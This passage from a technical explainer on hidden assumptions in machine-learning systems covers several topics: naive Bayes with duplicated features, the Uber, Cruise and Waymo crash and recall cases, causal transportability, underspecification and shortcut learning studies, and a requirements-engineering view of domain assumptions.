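If the database records the fever twice, once as a box ticked by the nurse and once as a flag set by the thermometer, naive Bayes multiplies by 10 both times.

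| Times the sign is recorded | Odds according to naive Bayes | Predicted probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 10 to 99 | 9% | 9% |
| Twice | 100 to 99 | 50% | 9% |
| Three times | 1,000 to 99 | 91% | 9% |

The correct factor for the second record is P(x₂ | x₁, ill) / P(x₂ | x₁, well). Anyone with the first record also has the second, whether ill or well, so this factor is 1 and the odds should not change.

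Such a classifier can still rank patients well. If the database holds every sign three times, naive Bayes cubes each patient's combined factor, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1 but leaves the patients in the same order. Choosing the more likely class is also easier than getting the probability right, because the estimated probability only has to fall on the correct side of 50%. Pedro Domingos and Michael Pazzani showed in 1997 that naive Bayes can make the best possible choice of class even when the features depend strongly on each other.

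Uneven duplication damages the ranking. Suppose a rarer sign multiplies the odds by 50 and appears in the database once, while the fever appears three times. If we ignore the small effect of absent signs, a patient with only the rare sign gets a probability of 34%, which is right, and a patient with only the fever gets 91%, so the hospital would treat the wrong patient first.

Unlike a bad label, this mistake shows up in held-out data, because only 9% of the patients given a 91% chance of illness are ill. Developers can correct the probabilities by replacing each predicted probability with the rate of illness observed among patients who received it. The correction stops working if the hospital drops one of the duplicate fields.

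### A pedestrian pushing a bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the findings of its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

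Uber's software assigned each object to a category, such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", and used the category to predict where the object would go. It could predict that a pedestrian near a crossing would cross the road, but the board wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019).

The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, "other" and bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the category changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated objects classified as "other" as stationary, and it sometimes predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would continue along its own lane. Herzberg was walking steadily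 towards the car's path, so extrapolating her recent positions, without using any category, would probably have predicted the crossing.

The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before it happened. A car travelling at about 45 mph needs 29 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. Without braking, it covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, so even immediate braking at that rate would not have stopped the car in time. Uber had also programmed the system to delay emergency braking by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms.

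The design relied on the narrow assumptions that people cross roads at crossings and that an object's category stays the same long enough to predict its path. Some press accounts described the car as ignoring jaywalkers, which is misleading because the software tracked Herzberg until the crash.

The board named a human failure as the probable cause. The operator was looking at her phone when she should have been watching the road, ready to take over. The board also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. It traced these failings to the company's safety culture. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and rarely checked the recordings of what they did. Other factors were that Herzberg, impaired by drugs, crossed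 away from a crosswalk, and that Arizona supervised testing weakly.

Uber later told the board that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, the original design was a necessary part of the cause, but Uber had changed many things at once, so the result does not show how much either assumption contributed. An attentive operator could probably also have prevented the death. The case for testing on public roads relied on operators to catch what the software missed, but Uber had done little to check that they were watching.

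### The hidden front of a bus

On 23 March 2023, a wrong prediction about a San Francisco city bus caused a minor crash. A driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of the bus at about 10 mph. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), a recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

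The car detected the front and rear sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop. When the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed down, but the software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would keep moving with it, so the car braked too late.

The model correctly treated the two sections of a bus as moving together, but an outdated guess about the hidden section overrode the car's observations of the visible one. The same connection could have supported the opposite inference, that the front must be slowing because the rear is. The error in the predicted position grows quickly. If a bus travelling at 8 metres per second brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it covers 15 metres in three seconds instead of 24, so a prediction of constant speed is wrong by about two car lengths.

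Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023 and updated all 300 affected systems within two days of the crash. It knew of no other collisions with the same cause. It left the form's field for the cause blank, so an outsider cannot tell whether engineers had chosen this rule or a programmer had implemented a better one incorrectly. But it described the defect precisely enough for another company to reproduce the situation in a test. In its own account of the recall, Cruise did not blame the bus, which it said had behaved reasonably and predictably.

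### Waymo and flooded streets

Waymo has disclosed less about why its cars have had trouble with floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. Waymo recalled all 3,791 cars with the affected systems, and described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

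This establishes that the car did not simply miss the water, that Waymo considered the response wrong, and that the problem affected the whole fleet, but not why the car kept going. The software may have had a category for standing water and usually responded to it by slowing down, which would be sensible for puddles. It may have misjudged the depth, given too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road, or contained a coding error. Waymo left the cause blank, and no public evidence distinguishes between these explanations.

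The company has been more forthcoming about other recalls. In a July 2026 filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it said cars drove into motorway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. An engineer reading this at least knows to test the car's priorities, among other things.

When Waymo filed the flood recall, it had no permanent fix. NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the remedy. In the meantime, Waymo changed its maps and used weather-related controls to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This interim remedy itself assumed that Waymo could tell in advance where and when flooding was likely.

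A storm in Atlanta on 20 May showed the weakness of that assumption. AJC (2026) reported that streets flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. Waymo said that official alerts were only one of the inputs to its monitoring. It had to recover one car, and several others were temporarily stuck. Waymo did not answer AJC's question about how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main. Waymo suspended service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

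An AJC videographer riding in a Waymo that day got stuck three times. She said the car drove into one flooded road at normal speed and, under a bridge, took the lane with more water while cars in the other lane were getting through. If she was right about the speed, the car may have failed to recognise the water on that road, which would be a different fault from the one in the recall. The car's own records would be needed to settle this.

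In San Francisco on 18 November, the reported problem was the reverse. A Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes, according to Barmann's (2026) *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*. Another passenger spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times, and he could no longer reach support. He guessed that too many people were calling at once, which would resemble what happened during the blackout of December 2025, but nobody has confirmed this. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. It said it had tracked the storm in advance and had already reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents.

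That register links no regulatory or court document to the November stoppages. Waymo announced two recalls later that month, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, but they concerned closed motorway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Given the sequence of events, Waymo could have made its cars more cautious after April, causing them to stop too readily, but the cars may instead have mistaken the spouting water for a solid obstacle.

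Even a car that recognises every flood needs a rule for when to stop, and the rule depends on how much harm a stop does. Suppose driving into deep water does 100 units of harm and stopping for shallow water does 1. If p is the chance that the water is too deep, stopping is better when 100p > 1 − p, or when p is above about 1%. If stopping for shallow water would block the only passable lane, it might do 20 units of harm, and the threshold would rise to about 17%. A rule designed for one puddle on an ordinary day would therefore make cars stop far too often when half the city is under water. Waymo avoided the choice during the next storms by pausing its service in advance.

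### Which way the causes run

Designers also make assumptions about causes when they use a model at a new site. A causal diagram represents these assumptions as arrows from causes to effects. In the 2010s, Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim used such diagrams to work out when findings from one site apply at another, a property they called transportability. For a predictive model with inputs X and outcome Y, the learned rule P(Y | X) applies at the new site if, once X is known, knowing the site provides no further information about Y.

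In this diagram, it carries over:

hospital → dose → side effect

Suppose doctors at one hospital give 20% of patients a high dose of a drug and the rest a low dose, while doctors at another give 80% the high dose. At both hospitals, the drug causes side effects in 10% of patients on the low dose and 30% of those on the high dose. The overall rate of side effects is 14% at the first hospital and 26% at the second, but a model that has learned the rate for each dose is right at both.

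Now consider a model that infers a disease from a fever:

hospital → disease → fever

This is label shift, as with the medical test at two clinics, so P(X | Y) carries over to the new hospital but P(Y | X) does not. The hospital can therefore keep the factor of 10 for a fever and replace the starting odds with its own. If 10% of its patients have the disease, a patient with a fever has a 53% chance of having it.

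These conclusions depend at least as much on the missing arrows as on the ones drawn. If the second hospital's patients are also older, and age makes side effects more likely, another path leads from the hospital to the side effect through age instead of dose. A model without age as an input will then be wrong at that hospital. The asthma rule in the pneumonia data was unsafe for a related reason, because asthma lowered the death rate through intensive care, which the model did not include.

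Data from a single hospital cannot determine the direction of an arrow between two variables, because both ways of factoring their joint probability fit the data equally well. Experiments and medical knowledge can determine the direction, and records from several hospitals can help. If P(Y | X) is the same at five hospitals with very different dosing habits, it is more likely to hold at a sixth, though the sixth may differ in a way the others did not.

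### Building structure in or learning it

The main argument for building structure into a model is that the model needs less data when the structure is right. If a neural network layer turns a 100 × 100 pixel image into another grid of the same size, and every input pixel can influence every output, the layer has 100 million weights to learn. A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the image, and a 3 × 3 filter has nine weights. This design assumes that nearby pixels matter most and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, so a network trained on pictures with cats on the left can also recognise cats on the right.

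Physical laws can reduce the data needed even further. Someone who knows that a dropped object falls ½gt² metres in t seconds, ignoring air resistance, only has to estimate g, and can then predict a fall longer than any in the data. Conventional weather models also use physical laws, which helps them forecast record-breaking days.

A wrong built-in structure causes errors that more data cannot remove. Suppose a designer decides that turning an image upside down should never change its label. This is reasonable for microscope images of cells, but an upside-down handwritten 6 looks like a 9, so the model has to give both the same label. If all ten digits are equally common, it will mislabel half of the 6s and 9s, and its error rate can hardly fall below 10%, even with unlimited training examples.

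The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known case for learning structure from data in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into systems, which helped at first, but that general methods with more computing power later did better. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google found a clear example in 2020 with their vision transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network. Trained on 1.3 million pictures, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. When pretrained on up to 300 million pictures, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks.

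Sutton's argument is strongest where data are plentiful and resemble the cases the system will handle. Chess and Go programs can generate as many games as they need, and the rules never change. Driverless cars cover many miles but rarely encounter a deep flood or a bus whose rear half hides its front half, so averages over those miles are little guide to such cases. Simulation can supply more of them, but the simulator's designers then have to decide how water and buses behave. Data augmentation, a common technique, also relies on developers' assumptions. Developers who train on rotated copies of each image assume that rotation does not change the label, and they build that assumption into the data instead of the network.

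Designers can combine approaches by building in a default that evidence overrides. For example, the software can predict an object's path from its category while the category is stable, and from its recent positions when the category keeps changing. It could then predict the path of a woman pushing a bicycle from a record of where she had been a second earlier, without needing a category for her.

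## Assumptions the data leave undecided

Designers fix some of a model's assumptions in advance, and training is supposed to settle the rest from the data. Often the data can't settle them. The shopper's rules about colour and softness, for example, scored the same because the dark mangoes were also the soft ones. Suppose each rule errs on 5% of mangoes, and softness is what matters. If a new supplier sends fruit whose colour and softness agree only half the time, the softness rule still errs on 5%, but the colour rule errs on 50%.

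The formal definition of underspecification starts with F, the class of models that a training procedure chooses from, and R*, the lowest risk that any of them has on the training distribution. For a small tolerance ε, the near-optimal models are

F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R* + ε }

D'Amour and colleagues call a procedure underspecified if it could return many different members of F*.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, which involves no neural network. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate of β a day and stay infectious for D days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. But at the peak, 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and under 5% in the second. A program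 that fits the model to early data will return different pairs depending on the value of D at which its search starts. Epidemiologists choose between the pairs using outside evidence, such as how long patients stay infectious.

### When the data favour the wrong rule

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold when the model is used. A model can come to rely on a shortcut through underspecification or through what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure, in which the best predictor on the training data has to use the misleading feature.

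In a 2019 study, Winkler and colleagues examined a neural network that diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. The network relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so a model that ignores the ink discards information about the label. But the model is supposed to help with the diagnosis, so when it is used, nobody will have marked the lesion yet.

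Suppose a model that uses only the lesion misclassifies 10% of the test photographs, and one that also uses the ink misclassifies 5%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, F* excludes the safer, lesion-only model, and every training run will produce a model that uses the ink. The developers then have to change the data, for instance by photographing lesions before anyone marks them. If both models misclassified 5%, the developers could use the safer one without lowering the test score, but they would need a way to select it.

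Retraining helps to tell the two failures apart. Copies of a model that differ only by chance should share a structural defect, whereas an underspecified procedure may give each copy a different weakness. A shared weakness is less conclusive evidence, because training can favour the same shortcut every time even though an equally accurate alternative exists. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed how this happens with simple linear classifiers on easy tasks that can be solved without the shortcut. They traced it to two kinds of skew that a shortcut creates in the data, one geometric and one statistical. Statistical skew slows training, so a classifier that learns the shortcut early can take a very long time to drop it.

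### Changing only the random seed

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in working systems with a simple protocol:

1. Train the same model several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the starting weights.
2. Confirm that the copies have nearly equal scores on ordinary test data.
3. Run every copy on a stress test, an evaluation on inputs chosen to check one stated expectation about the model's behaviour.
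4. Compare the spread of scores on the two tests, and check whether the ordinary score predicts the other one and whether the copies differ by more than chance.

A wide spread is evidence of underspecification, but a narrow one does not rule it out, because new seeds reach only part of F*.

They applied the protocol to two image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50, a standard network, 50 times on ImageNet. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet. The stress tests used ImageNet pictures with artificial damage at the highest severity, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

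| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. Their scores on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict their scores on damaged ones, partly because the ordinary scores hardly differed. Scores varied much less on ObjectNet, but any two copies gave different answers on 51% of its pictures, compared with 16% on ordinary ImageNet.

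The medical case was a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. Such models could be most useful in clinics with few specialists, and these clinics will use whatever camera they own. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies that differed only in their random starting point for the last stage of training. They tested the copies on 3,712 images from the usual test set and 287 from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied significantly more on the new camera, after allowing for its smaller sample (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Two copies had almost identical calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly differed on the new one. A hospital that received one of these two copies could not have told from the test score which one it had.

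A similar test of a skin-condition model gave weaker evidence. The copies' accuracy seemed to vary more than chance would explain for only one of four skin types (p = 0.03), and one such result in four is not very surprising. D'Amour and colleagues describe it as exploratory.

The protocol also shows that a model doesn't always need a shortcut to be accurate. BERT is a language model from 2018 that developers adapt to particular tasks. D'Amour and colleagues trained it from scratch five times, and adapted each version 20 times to the task of judging how similar two sentences are. They measured whether each of the 100 copies rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other jobs. The correlation between a copy's gender associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The copies that relied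 more on gender were little, if any, more accurate.

### Accuracy on the line

Copies of one model have nearly the same test score, so the score reveals little about how they differ. Comparing models of very different quality is more reassuring. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues reported that across many models, accuracy on familiar data closely predicts accuracy on new data. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because the models fall near a straight line on a suitably scaled chart. The ImageNet models that kept their order on freshly collected photographs are an example. Many researchers took the pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, since a model that relied on a shortcut for its good score should do worse than its rivals when the shortcut fails.

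*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports exceptions in several datasets, where models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the line itself can result from averaging over very different cases.

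In an invented example, model A is right for 90% of patients at the hospital that supplied the training data, and model B is right for 80%. A second hospital has 60 patients whose scans look familiar and 40 whose scans look different. A is right for 57 of the first group and 20 of the second, a total of 77. B is right for 42 and 28, a total of 70. A is more accurate overall at both hospitals, but it is less accurate than B for the 40 patients whose scans look different.

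Nobody told Salaudeen and colleagues which patients to look at, so they wrote an algorithm, OODSelect, to find them ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution). It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on data from the first setting, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data from there.
2. Run every model on the data from the new setting, and record which examples each one gets right.
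3. Fix a subset size S. Give every new example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights step by step to make the correlation between the models' accuracy in the first setting and their weighted accuracy in the new one as low as possible. A penalty keeps the weights' total close to S.
4. Repeat for other sizes, and report the largest subset for which the correlation is −0.3 or lower.

The table shows those subsets for seven standard tests. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so a few unusual ones cannot dominate it.

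| Task | Subset's share of the new data | Correlation, all new data | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 75% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments | 50% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, first new hospital | 25% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tumour slides, second new hospital | 40% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Objects in photographs | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
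| Animals in camera traps | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Objects in sketches | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the model with the best average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. Her claim is stronger than the criterion behind the percentages, since a correlation of −0.3 is only a loose tendency. In two of the seven tests the rank correlation was positive, so models that did well in the first setting still tended to rank higher on the subset. The 6% comes from one of those two tests. For chest X-rays, the claim is much better supported on a somewhat smaller subset. On 40,000 of the 71,433 images, or 56%, the rank correlation was −0.98, so the order of the models almost exactly reversed.

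### Choosing the subset afterwards

Anyone who sees the answers before choosing the test cases can make almost any model look bad. If a weaker model is right about some patients whom a stronger one gets wrong, testing both on only those patients will make the stronger model look worse.

Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by dividing the models into three groups. They used 60% to choose the subset, 20% to tune the method, and the remaining 20% to calculate the correlations. In a further check on the chest X-rays, they chose the subset using some families of network and tested it on others, and the reversal was weaker but still there. Random subsets of reasonable size kept the usual positive correlation. These are good reasons to think that the reversal reflects something in the images and the training data, not accidents of particular models.

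But all the models learned from the same training data, and the selection was tested on new models but not on new images. OODSelect also needs to know which answers are correct, so a hospital can't use it to tell whether its next patient belongs to the affected group. A description of the group would help, and Salaudeen and colleagues found some differences. For example, 68% of the selected chest X-rays had a label for a miscellaneous pleural condition, compared with 61% of all the new ones, but that difference is too small to identify the patients at risk.

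The percentages also exaggerate how many patients the better model fails. Suppose that out of 100 patients, only model A is right about 30, only model B is right about 20, and the two do equally well on the other 50. A is better overall. If an analyst drops 11 of the 30 patients that only A gets right, A is worse than B on the remaining 89% of patients, but B would have helped only 20 of them. Looking for the largest possible subset encourages including patients for whom A is better or the two models do equally well. A correlation also doesn't measure how much worse the better models do.

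Wrong labels are another possible cause. When a task has two answers and an image is mislabelled, a good model will often be marked wrong and a poor one right, which reverses their order even if neither uses a shortcut. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so their method was not simply finding difficult or mislabelled cases. This doesn't rule out wrong labels, because if every model fails on the hardest images, the correlation there is zero whatever the reason for the failures. For the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays, moreover, the correlation was −0.44.

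So accuracy on the line is not good evidence that shortcuts are rare, even though the subsets were chosen afterwards. A developer can still use the pattern to pick the model with the best average. However, searching for the subsets does make the individual percentages unreliable as estimates of how many people a model would harm.

### Large general models

Most of these experiments used models that learned one task from one dataset. Today's leading models learn from a large part of the internet, and there is a good case that this reduces the problem, because broad data remove many of the coincidences that shortcuts depend on. A model that has only seen cows in fields can treat grass as a sign of a cow, but one that has also seen cows on beaches, in barns and in cartoons gets a lower training loss by recognising the animal.

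The results for BiT fit this account. It was nearly three times as accurate as ResNet-50 on pixelated pictures and twice as accurate on ObjectNet, where its copies disagreed half as often as ResNet-50's did. BiT was also a bigger network, so the data may not explain all of the improvement. Its copies still varied about 20 times as much on pictures with altered contrast as on ordinary ones.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested general vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, without training them on the tasks. The reversal disappeared, and correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers caution against reading this as robustness. Either the models had not learned the first setting's particular shortcuts because they were not trained on it, or they had already seen all of the images, which are mostly public.

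Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, searched for shortcuts that general models use. GPT-4o, then a leading model, got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images wrong. It picked out 1,717 of these errors that might come from a shortcut, and human reviewers kept 194. In one typical case, a model shown someone with an umbrella answers that it is raining, although the sun is shining. For each case, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

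All 15 models tested did worse than guessing on the 124 original images. The best model scored 37.9%, while guessing would have scored 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

The low scores are partly a result of the selection, since GPT-4o scored 15% on questions chosen because it had failed them. The other models' scores are more informative, because a model that was guessing would have scored near 40.7%. They tended to choose the same wrong answers as GPT-4o, like the language models that share each other's mistakes. On the generated images, which were included whether or not GPT-4o had failed them, accuracy ranged from 23% to 51%. The study does not establish how common such errors are, since its filters removed nearly all the questions. Every model in it dates from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

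*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a test from Google researchers, provides more recent evidence. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answers them repeatedly. On a single try, the five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 86%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

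Some of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Each family also had to start from a question that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong in four attempts, so the exam contains more traps than an ordinary set of easy questions. Still, the five best models answered every family correctly at least some of the time, so they were able to answer correctly but did not do so reliably.

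The exam shows that, for the leading models of late 2026, a right answer to one question is imperfect evidence that the model will answer a near-identical one correctly. It does not measure shortcuts directly, because a wrong count of mugs could have many causes. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. Testing directly for underspecification would mean training a leading model several times with different seeds, which would be extremely expensive.

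Together, these results suggest that broad training has made shortcuts rarer and less damaging without eliminating them. Large models now mostly avoid the failures that come from learning one narrow dataset, but a high average score is still not enough to identify the rule that produced it.

### Removing shortcuts

Developers who know about a shortcut can try to train it away. Yang and colleagues first tried warning the models about misleading features, which raised GPT-4o's score on the original images from 16% to 42%, about the level of guessing. They then trained a small Qwen model on generated images for some of the shortcuts and tested it on shortcuts it had not seen. Its accuracy rose from 35% to 78%. The held-out set had only about 25 shortcuts, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gain is large. However, accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 percentage points. An umbrella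 usually does mean rain, so a model that stops using such clues also loses some correct answers.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods for correcting image classifiers. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unrelated cues.) In one of their datasets, the task is to tell smiling people from unsmiling ones. The researchers added a watermark to each photograph, bold on most of the smiling faces and faint on most of the others, and the network learned to look at the watermark. Two of the methods work by rebalancing:

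- Group DRO trains the network to do better on whichever group has the highest loss, where a group is a combination of label and watermark.
- Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group.

The other three methods use tools for explaining a network's decisions. Two locate the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the watermark. One removes that direction, and the other penalises the network for being sensitive to it. The last method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, alters a photograph just enough to change the network's answer. If the alteration changed the watermark and the person is still smiling, the method adds the new photograph to the training data with its old label.

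The methods based on explanations generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. Bender led the team that invented that method, so an independent comparison would be useful. Delzer and Bender also applied Group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, which may have put Group DRO at a disadvantage because developers usually apply it from the start of training. Earlier independent benchmarks had mixed results, and in some of them ordinary training did as well as the leading corrections.

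All the methods except counterfactual knowledge distillation need a group label for each photograph. Such labels rarely exist, so Delzer and Bender tested these methods with both the true groups and groups from an automatic tool. The tool maps which parts of each image influenced the network and sorts the maps into clusters. It had trouble with complicated features and very small groups.

Delzer and Bender also found that validation scores, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, were unreliable. Previous studies had often used validation data with many examples that break the shortcut, but Delzer and Bender kept the shortcut almost as strong in the validation data as in the training data, as it would be for a hospital with a small and biased collection of images.

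Suppose that 392 of 400 validation photographs follow the watermark pattern and 8 break it, 4 of them smiling and 4 not. A network that uses only the watermark scores 98%. A network that uses faces and misclassifies 5% of every group scores 95%, so a developer who compares overall accuracy picks the wrong network. If the developer instead chooses by the score on the worst group, that score is imprecise because each small group has only four photographs. A network with 75% accuracy in such a group has a 32% chance of a perfect score there, and one with 90% accuracy has a 34% chance of at least one mistake. To measure 90% accuracy to within five percentage points, the developer would need about 140 photographs in each small group, or about 14,000 in total at the same proportions.

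## Finding assumptions by analysing the system

Photographs that would show that a model is using a watermark as a shortcut are expensive to collect, and nobody will collect them unless they already suspect the watermark. Developers can form such suspicions by reasoning about the system before testing it.

### How practitioners handle assumptions

Mothilal and colleagues found little evidence of this kind of reasoning in their 22 interviews. Most participants started projects with less information than they wanted and discovered assumptions along the way. One technical lead described taking some things for granted, building the model, and looking for leakage only if the results were surprisingly good. Another practitioner spoke of an "innocent until proven guilty mindset". Checking assumptions only after a surprising result misses those that cause no surprise. The algorithm that used health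 costs as a measure of illness predicted costs accurately, so its developers had no odd result to investigate.

Participants recorded assumptions in requirements documents, change logs or team meetings, and rarely updated the record after acting on one. A few used dedicated trackers, which typically held a short description and an owner's name but seldom a reason. Most people wrote assumptions as statements, such as "the data are representative", without saying which claim each one supported. If an assumption later proves false, a reader can't tell which conclusions to reconsider.

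The researchers chose the 22 interviewees from 52 people who answered calls on Slack and LinkedIn. Sixteen were men, 18 were in the Global North and ten worked at technology companies. The interviews are good evidence that these habits exist, but not of how common they are. People who volunteer to discuss assumptions for an hour probably think about them more than their colleagues do, so ordinary practice may be even less careful.

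### Domain assumptions and requirements

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system must achieve, has a compact way to tie an assumption to its claim. In 1997 Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson distinguished the requirement R, which is what people want to be true in the world, from the specification S, which is what the machine must do. The domain assumptions D are facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. A design is adequate if

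D, S ⊨ R

which means that R is true in every situation where D and S are both true.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft accident that fits this form. Thrust reversers slow a plane after landing but are dangerous in the air, so R was that pilots can use them on the ground but not in the air. The software enabled them when signals such as weight on the wheels and wheel spin indicated a landing. D was that these signals are present whenever the plane is on the ground. On a very wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water, so the pilots could not activate the reversers and the plane ran off the end. The software had met its specification, but D was false.

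In a machine-learning system, part of S is learned, so engineers can't simply read what it will do. D also has to include the assumption that the training data resemble the conditions of use. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, propose a framework called REAL that uses failures to improve all three parts:

1. Engineers write D as a set of conditions that can vary, such as a pedestrian's size and the weather, with limits on each.
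2. A search program combines these conditions and runs the system in a simulator, looking for cases where R fails.
3. The engineers discard unrealistic cases and those outside the intended conditions, then group the rest by the obstacle they share.
4. For each obstacle, they change S, make R more precise, or revise D to state the assumption that failed. Then they search again.

Bennaceur and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. The original detector consistently missed children. The assumption that pedestrians are "visible" contained a hidden assumption that they look large enough in the picture for the detector to recognise them. In normal weather, retraining on 1,000 examples of children reduced the collision rate in the previously failing scenarios from 100% to zero. Without retraining, a rule to brake gently when the detector was unsure left two collisions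 in 25 runs.

A larger detector was more accurate but still led to late braking at short distances. The researchers attribute this to its 1.6 milliseconds of extra processing time. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 2 cm in that time, so something else probably contributed.

This example is the only evaluation in the paper. It involved no outside stakeholders and no comparison with another way of working, and the fog test had only five runs for each type of pedestrian. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of REAL from that of retraining. The search is also limited to conditions that somebody has listed. Engineers would have to add dogs and falling pedestrians to the simulator's scenarios before they could find out how the car reacts to them.

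Revising D can also be a way to avoid fixing the system, because engineers can remove any failure on paper by excluding the conditions that cause it. The claim "the car brakes for pedestrians, except in fog" may be accurate, but somebody then has to keep the car out of fog, just as Waymo had to keep its cars away from floods.

### Hazard analysis of a help line

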